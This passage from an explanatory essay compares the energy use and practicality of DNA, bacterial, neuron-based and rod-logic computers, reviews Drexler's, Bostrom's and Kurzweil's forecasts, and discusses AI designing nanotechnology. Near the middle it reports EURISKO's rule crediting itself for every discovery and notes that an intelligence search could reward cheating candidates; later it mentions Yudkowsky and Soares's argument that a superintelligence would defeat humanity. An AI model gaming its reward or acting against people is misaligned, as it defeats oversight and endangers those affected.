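The figure for input DNA is based on the energy cells use to copy DNA. An automaton destroys five base pairs, or ten nucleotides, at every step. At about 230 kT per nucleotide, replacing them takes 2,300 kT, nearly 70 times the energy the step releases. Making the DNA for 1,000 steps as cells do would still take about a tenth of the energy of a B200 operation. Making it chemically in a laboratory would probably take much more.

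A bigger machine would reduce some of this extra energy use per operation. Adleman's heating equipment could process far more DNA for about the same energy, and one life-support system could serve many neural cultures. But the automata need new DNA for every step, so the energy needed to make it grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Reading the results can take just as much energy. The filaments in the 2016 actin maze made 23 crossings a second and used about 10^-12 watts in total. If the microscope and camera drew 100 watts, the whole system used about 4 joules per crossing. Electrical sensors might use far less, but they too would need to count every filament.

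Even an ideal molecular computer needs energy to start and end each computation, in addition to any energy its steps use, according to *What would it take to build a thermodynamically reversible Universal Turing machine?* (2021), which considers a molecular design. A short computation has fewer steps over which to spread that energy. The theory is also incomplete, since *Entropy production bounds for systems running computer programs* describes the energy needed to execute a program as largely unexplored.

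Kempes and colleagues did a similar calculation for bacteria. They divided the total energy that bacteria use to build proteins, including replacements for proteins that have broken down, by the number of amino acids that go into new cells. The energy per amino acid is highest in small bacteria and falls in larger ones towards the amount the ribosome itself uses to add each amino acid.

Comparisons should also count all the energy that chips need. The Xeon Phi figure leaves out moving data to and from memory, which Konopik and colleagues say uses more energy than the arithmetic. The B200 figure leaves out the energy a data centre uses for cooling and networking, though this is usually less than the chips use. In a CL1, by contrast, the supporting equipment uses at least about 500,000 times as much energy as the neurons.

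### Could computers be as cheap as crops?

Living things make copies of themselves from cheap raw materials, so a computer that could reproduce might cost little more than a crop. Konopik and colleagues make the weaker claim that DNA and motor proteins are cheap to mass-produce and easy to add in the amounts a problem requires.

Reaching Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second would take at least 2.4 × 10^20 bacteria. With enough food and space, one cell dividing every 40 minutes could produce that many in 68 doublings, or about 45 hours, but they would weigh around 240 tonnes.

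Feeding them would be harder than growing them. They would use 34 megawatts, and sugar provides roughly 16 million joules per kilogram, so they would need about 180 tonnes of sugar a day. They would consume more than their own weight in less than two days. Gene circuits are inefficient, though an efficient computer could be cheap to grow and run.

Few of the other proposals involve much self-copying. Stem cells can multiply, but the neurons made from them generally don't. Enzymes can copy DNA, although somebody has to design the sequences and mix them in the right proportions. Motor proteins come from living tissue, but the channels they move through have to be made with an electron beam. Drexler's factories, which nobody has built, would build more factories.

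Crops also tolerate variation that would make most computers fail. A few weak plants barely affect a wheat harvest, whereas one metallic nanotube can stop a transistor from switching off. Even cells that copy themselves well are hard to keep uniform, because those with broken circuits may grow faster and outnumber the working ones.

Experiments with DNA tiles show how quickly defects add up. The tiles are small, rigid pieces of DNA with ends that stick only to matching tiles, so the pattern they form can carry out a calculation. A tile normally needs two bonds to stay in place. One that matches on only one side should fall off, but its neighbours sometimes lock it in first. Sager, Farfel and Stefanovic (2006), in *Nanocomputing*, give an error rate of 1% to 10% per tile for flat structures built without error correction. One set of tiles designed to count in binary, with each row building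 on the last, counted accurately only to 7 or 8.

At an error rate of 1% per tile, a patch of 100 tiles would have a 37% chance of having no errors. At 10%, the chance would be about 1 in 38,000. Error correction can improve these odds, but a computer would need many more than 100 tiles.

Wiring is probably the biggest obstacle to manufacture, since copying a part doesn't connect it to anything. The human brain shows that this isn't a fundamental barrier, because it grows from a single cell into a network of 86 billion neurons. But nobody knows how to write genetic instructions that would grow a different computer to a chosen design, and a brain needs years of learning after it has grown.

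The neurons' short lifetime also adds to the cost of a CL1, since its owner would have to replace and retrain them at least twice a year. The cells are presumably a small part of the unit's price, compared with the electrodes, fluids and skilled labour. Self-copying would make computers as cheap as crops only if it also provided the wiring, support equipment and quality control.

### How close the brain already is to the limit

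If evolution has already brought the brain close to the physical limits, nanotechnology has little room to improve on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, had claimed that the brain was about a million times less energy-efficient than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI, argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the limit for a device of its size.

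Cannell argues that an operation at the bare Landauer limit would be useless because it would fail half the time or take forever. A reliable bit needs about one electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, which is around 56 times the limit. He estimates that a wire loses about this much energy for every nanometre a bit travels, or roughly 10^-13 joules per bit per millimetre, which is close to what real chips use. For all the brain's wiring, this estimate gives a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt.

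Cannell next treats a signal at a synapse as an analogue multiplication, in which the number of charged particles represents a value. Random variation in that number is about the square root of the total, so telling 256 levels apart (8-bit precision) takes around 256², or 65,000 particles. He rounds this to 100,000 and estimates another 0.1 to 1 watt for the brain's synapses. The brain uses 10 to 20 watts.

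*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, disputes all of these steps. A reliable bit may need a lot of stored energy, but the computer can in principle recover all of it except the Landauer minimum when it erases the bit. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. A computer can also multiply digitally instead of using heaps of charged particles. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers this way erases at most 16 bits, which takes 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version.

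A rough calculation shows how much depends on the choice of limit. On Carlsmith's central guess, the brain uses

20 watts ÷ 10^15 per second = 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation,

or about 125,000 electronvolts. This is about 20 times Cannell's minimum for a multiplication, but nearly 400,000 times the minimum in the reply. The two sides mostly disagree about which computers the limit should cover.

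Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which lose all of a bit's energy when they erase it. His figure is reasonable for those computers, since an ordinary 8-bit multiplier has a few thousand transistors and would also use thousands of electronvolts at one electronvolt per transistor. He accepted that he should say "conventional computation" more consistently. The complaint in the reply about his wording still seems fair, because an engineering limit is much weaker than a law of thermodynamics, and future engineers might find a way around it.

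Some evidence suggests that Cannell's wire formula isn't a strict limit even for ordinary electronics. A reader commenting on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that a 100-metre copper network cable carries 10 billion bits per second in each direction, using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 × 10^-15 joules per bit per millimetre, below the 10^-14 he gave for low-voltage wires with complex error correction. A thick cable may be a poor guide to the tiny wires inside a chip, where Cannell's formula fits better.

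In 2023 a contest offered $250 for checking Cannell's claims. It drew more than 100 detailed comments, according to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. The organiser picked four winners for contributing new technical arguments, so the awards don't show who was right.

Specialists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed for Carlsmith's report generally expected a large gap. David Wolpert, one of Kempes's co-authors, said in *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre, and he expected this to be very far from the theoretical limit. The physicist Jess Riedel took a similar view, noting in *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) that biological systems sometimes use gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

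The ribosome uses about 26 times the theoretical minimum energy, which makes it much better evidence of biological efficiency. Kempes and colleagues chose protein building because it is reliable, repeatable and easy to treat as a digital operation, and they warn that their count leaves out most of what a cell computes. Neurons contain ribosomes, but that doesn't make their electrical signals efficient.

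Going by the ribosome's figure, nanomachines could cut the energy used for that kind of copying by at most a factor of 26, unless they used reversible steps. There may be much more room for savings in computing generally. If Cannell is right, an irreversible nanocomputer could use perhaps a tenth or a twentieth of the brain's energy. He also thinks the brain is 10 to 100 times wider than it needs to be, although a smaller one would be harder to cool. In the comments on the reply, one critic argued that shorter wires would produce less heat and a thinner device would be easier to cool, so shrinking might have no drawback. Cannell answered that halving the width would at most halve the heat from wiring, but would cut the surface for removing it to a quarter.

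Larger savings would require reversible computers, which recover most of the energy they use. Drexler's rod logic and the later design with links and joints are meant to work this way. Rod logic would use about 375 electronvolts per instruction, a sixteenth of Cannell's minimum for a multiplication. Cannell doesn't deny that reversible computers are physically possible, but he doubts they will be practical at room temperature and says almost nobody is working on them. The case that nanotechnology could be far more energy-efficient than the brain therefore depends heavily on reversible computing.

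## Whether more computing power would bring human-level AI

A computer more powerful than the brain would still need suitable software to do a person's work. People who expected nanotechnology to bring human-level AI relied on three premises: that the brain's abilities come from computation, that molecular computers could do the same computation at least as fast, and that somebody would then find the software. Most of the disagreement is about the software.

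### Drexler's faster brain

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler argued that the only serious case against thinking machines was the idea that mind is a special substance, and that brain scientists had found no evidence of such a substance. The brain also seemed complicated enough to produce a mind without one. If everyone on Earth watched a single brain at work, each person would have to track tens of thousands of active synapses at once.

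He estimated speed by comparing the brain's parts with electronic ones. A synapse responds in about a thousandth of a second, and experimental switches in 1986 were 100 million times faster. Signals in nerve fibres travel at less than 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. He used the smaller ratio and concluded that an electronic device organised like a brain would think roughly a million times as fast as a brain.

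Drexler imagined this device as a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, which would use 15 megawatts and need three tons of cooling water a minute. Every ten seconds it would do as much design work as an engineer does in a year. That works out to 15 watts for each brain's worth of thinking, about what a real brain uses. The design therefore needs parts that are much faster than the brain's but no more energy-efficient, so it could work even if Cannell is right that the brain is close to the practical limit of energy efficiency.

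He was more cautious about software. Programming a truly intelligent machine would require "new science", so he didn't think anyone could forecast it with confidence. Instead he proposed copying the brain. Molecular machines the size of viruses would examine it cell by cell. Engineers would then connect artificial neurons in the same pattern, without needing to understand how the pattern produces thought.

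Copying a working brain is probably the best answer to the software problem, because an accurate enough copy should also work. But it requires nanotechnology both to scan the brain and to run the copy. Engineers would also have to know which details of a neuron to reproduce, and scientists still disagree about that.

### Bostrom's and Kurzweil's dates

Bostrom reached similar conclusions about hardware without relying on nanotechnology. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Reaching Moravec's 10^14 would take about six doublings, and reaching 10^17 would take about 16. Assuming that speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, he expected supercomputers to reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. He mentioned molecular nanotechnology only in a note, as a longer-term consideration.

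He hoped the software could come from neuroscience. If researchers worked out the brain's learning rules and its structure at birth, a computer could learn much as a child does. He thought the starting structure might be fairly simple, because one part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can often take over the work of another. In one experiment, visual signals replaced the usual input to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, and that area became sensitive to visual features. His "wild guess" was that scientists would know enough by about 2012.

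Bostrom also attributed AI's poor record to slow hardware. The computers available to researchers in the 1970s performed about a million operations per second, which he compared to the computing power of an insect's brain. Their failure to match people was therefore weak evidence about what better hardware could do.

Kurzweil, by contrast, did expect computing to become molecular. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per $1,000 had kept growing through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to silicon chips. He predicted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019 and that a sixth technology would then take over. In a later talk, he said this technology would be three-dimensional molecular computing and would arrive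 in plenty of time.

*The Singularity Is Near* called carbon nanotubes the best candidate and claimed that a cubic inch of nanotube circuits could eventually be up to 100 million times as powerful as a brain. It predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power, by around 2020, and that the software would take about a decade longer.

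Kurzweil argued that the exact estimate of the brain's computing power hardly mattered, because even if it were a thousand times too low, exponential growth would make up the difference in about eight years. This is a good reply to the objection that he undercounted the work done by synapses, but a much weaker reply to doubts about software, which needn't improve at the same rate as hardware.

He didn't expect DNA computers to provide general intelligence. All their molecules have to perform the same operation at once, and he thought learning and reasoning would need processors that could each do something different. That reason is less convincing now, since AI chips spend much of their time doing the same multiplication and addition on many numbers at once. The bigger obstacle for DNA searches is that their molecules can't use one another's results.

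### Could brute force replace insight?

A bolder version of the argument doesn't rely on neuroscience. With enough computing power, a programmer could generate many candidate minds, test them, keep the best and make altered copies of those, much as evolution did. Some people who worry about AI expected somebody to try this once very powerful nanocomputers existed, and thought it would probably produce an AI that didn't care about people.

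A rough calculation shows what such a search might need. Suppose it runs for a million generations of 1,000 candidates each, and every candidate needs 20 years of experience to show what it can learn. At the speed of living neurons, the search would take 20 million years. Computers that simulated neurons a million times as fast could finish each generation in about ten minutes and the whole search in 20 years. Using Carlsmith's central guess for each candidate, they would have to perform

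1,000 candidates × 10^15 FLOP per second × 10^6 = 10^24 FLOP per second.

*The Singularity Is Near* describes a rod-based nanocomputer that would perform 10^21 calculations per second in a cubic centimetre, so the search would need about 1,000 of them. Together they would use 60 megawatts, based on the estimated energy use of rod logic. A gigawatt of B200 chips, running at full speed on 4-bit numbers, would take more than 2,000 years to do the same work.

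Natural evolution involved far more than a billion animals, and the calculation leaves out the computing power needed to simulate a world for the candidates to live in. But the calculation suggests that brute force depends on very fast parts. Slow biocomputers would help little, because each generation can't start until the results of the last are in.

The search also needs a good test of intelligence. Drexler describes EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University that won a national war-game tournament in 1981. It designed fleets overnight, tried them in a simulator and learned from the results. Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the success. In other work, one of the program's own rules got the highest possible rating by adding itself to the credits for every valuable discovery. A search for intelligence could likewise reward candidates that cheat.

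Sceptics replied in 2008 that hardware was no longer the obstacle. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer could already match typical estimates of the brain's computing power, but nobody knew what program to run on it. Some also doubted that any realistic amount of computing power would be enough to reach human-level AI by brute force.

Present AI falls somewhere between these views. Training calculates which way to adjust each weight, so developers aren't searching blindly, and they have needed better methods as well as more chips. But they don't understand in detail how the trained networks work, so large amounts of computation have replaced much of the insight.

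### What happened on silicon

Bostrom's hardware forecasts were accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, well above Moravec's figure. Frontier, the supercomputer that organoid researchers compared with the brain in 2023, performs about 10^18 FLOP per second, so silicon computers also passed the upper figure on time.

In 2005 Bostrom wrote that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. His original paper had made the case for expecting it by then, but he said he hadn't meant to deny that there was a case against.

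This delay seems to support the sceptics, but Blue Gene/L was powerful enough only by the standard of running a mind. Training GPT-4 on it would have taken

2.1 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ (2.6 × 10^14 per second) ≈ 8 × 10^10 seconds, or about 2,600 years,

even if each of its operations counted as a full FLOP. So for the kind of AI that eventually succeeded, the hardware was missing as well as the software.

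Bostrom's expectations about software were less accurate. He thought backpropagation, which adjusts a network's weights by working backwards from its errors, worked for up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. It is now the standard way to train networks with billions of weights. He also wondered where enough detailed feedback would come from. Language models get much of it by predicting the next word in ordinary text and comparing the prediction with the actual word.

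| Forecast | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: 10^14 operations per second | 2004 to 2008 | Blue Gene/L had passed it by 2005 |
| Bostrom: 10^17 operations per second | 2015 to 2024 | Frontier had passed it by 2023 |
| Bostrom: enough neuroscience to copy the brain's way of learning | About 2012 | Developers made progress with backpropagation instead |
| Kurzweil: 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 | About 2020 | A B200 comes close on 4-bit numbers but costs many times more |
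| Kurzweil: a molecular successor to the silicon chip | By 2019 | AI still runs on silicon |

Drexler suggested that automated engineering might be easier to achieve than a machine that could pass for a person in conversation. Language models instead became fluent in conversation first, and their engineering skills improved later.

Kurzweil was right that the computing power used for AI would keep growing quickly, but much of the recent growth came from buying more chips and running them for longer, and none of it required DNA, proteins or living neurons.

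### Where AI stands in 2026

AI systems now do some kinds of intellectual work that would take a skilled person many hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

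Other results are harder to interpret. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports scores on interactive problems that people can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% on another that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the findings of both resulting papers.

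Forecasts still differ by decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction, gave a median of 2047. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

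Part of the gap between the forecasts comes from their definitions. The institute's survey asked about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much higher bar than automating AI research. OpenAI's date is also a target the company set for its own product. However, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Human-level AI seems quite plausible well before 2050, but the measurements don't settle when it will arrive.

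### Could biocomputers ease the shortage of power and chips?

The software premise is much easier to defend now than it was in 1986, because some AI programs already improve with more computing power. Developers are struggling to get enough of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had planned capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of about 80-fold in early 2026 (Clubic, *'It surprised us'*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026.

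Electricity is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. The next table uses the energy figures given earlier to show what different machines could do with that much power. It leaves out cooling and assumes all the parts could work together.

| Machine | FLOP per second from 946 megawatts | Equivalent number of B200 chips |
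|---|---|---|
| B200 chips | 8.5 × 10^21 | 946,000 |
| CL1 units with living neurons | 8 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 | 8 to 38 |
| Engineered bacteria | 3 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^16 | 0.3 to 3 |
| DNA neural networks, with reheating | 8 × 10^11 | Less than 0.0001 |
| Rod-logic nanocomputers | 1.6 × 10^25, if one instruction equals one FLOP | 1.8 billion |

The biocomputers that researchers have built would make the electricity shortage far worse. Shared life support would help the CL1, but on Carlsmith's central guess of the brain's computing power, even a real brain is less than six times as efficient as a B200 at full speed. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP per second, it is more than 500 times as efficient, and neural tissue looks much more attractive, though someone would still have to wire and train it.

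DNA automata use very little energy, but their parts can't combine results. Using DNA to position nanotubes could perhaps help chipmakers build more efficient transistors. That wouldn't quickly relieve a chip shortage, since conventional factories would still have to do most of the manufacturing.

Rod logic is the exception, because at its estimated energy use, a training run the size of Grok 4's could finish in 100 days on about 3.5 kilowatts. B200 chips would need about 6.4 megawatts to do the same, even running at full speed on 4-bit numbers, and real training usually needs higher precision, which would take more power. A rod-logic machine would remove most of the electricity problem, but building one requires molecular manufacturing.

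### AI as the designer of nanotechnology

Powerful AI might arrive before molecular computers and then work out how to build them. Drexler expected the two technologies to speed each other up. Automated engineering would help people develop assemblers, and assemblers would then build the hardware for much faster AI.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives AI the larger role. It argues that cells prove tiny, self-copying factories are possible. Algae, for example, run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. Like Drexler in 1981, it also argues that designers aren't limited to evolution's small steps. Those steps have left inefficiencies such as a nerve in the giraffe that runs from the brain down the whole neck, around an artery near the heart, and back up to the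 throat.

The proposed route resembles Drexler's, which goes from proteins to harder materials to more precise machines. Natural proteins can already assemble a hard material, bone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence running on existing hardware to think at least 10,000 times as fast as people. Their best guess is that the task mostly requires thinking and that testing wouldn't take very long. They add that their book's main argument, that humanity would lose to a superintelligence, doesn't depend on nanotechnology.

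The main dispute is over the amount of testing. The forum post *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* discusses mechanosynthesis, the positioned chemistry that Drexler's assemblers would use. Critics point out that some simulations of diamond-building reactions gave very precise predictions that failed in the laboratory. An AI can't easily correct errors in a simulation without measurements that show where they are.

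Protein folding is evidence for both sides. AI now predicts many protein shapes that once took long laboratory work to determine, so thinking can replace a lot of experiments. However, the AI learned from a large collection of shapes that scientists had measured over decades, and mechanosynthesis has no comparable collection. Machine-learning models of the forces between atoms may help, but they too need reliable data.

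Fast thinking also can't shorten an experiment that depends on slow chemistry or cell growth. If the project needed 500 rounds of testing, each lasting a week and building on the last, it would take almost ten years even if the AI planned every round instantly. An AI might reduce the number of rounds by choosing better experiments or running many at once. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that the overall delay would only slightly hinder a superintelligence, but nobody knows how many rounds would have to happen in sequence.

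Drexler thought that experiments would slow AI systems doing engineering less than one might expect, because assemblers would follow precise specifications, letting designers rely more on calculation, and would build small test devices in minutes. Until someone has a working assembler, however, the AI would have to use ordinary laboratories, with their usual delays. If it needed to be at least as capable as human scientists to succeed, human-level AI would exist before the first molecular computer.
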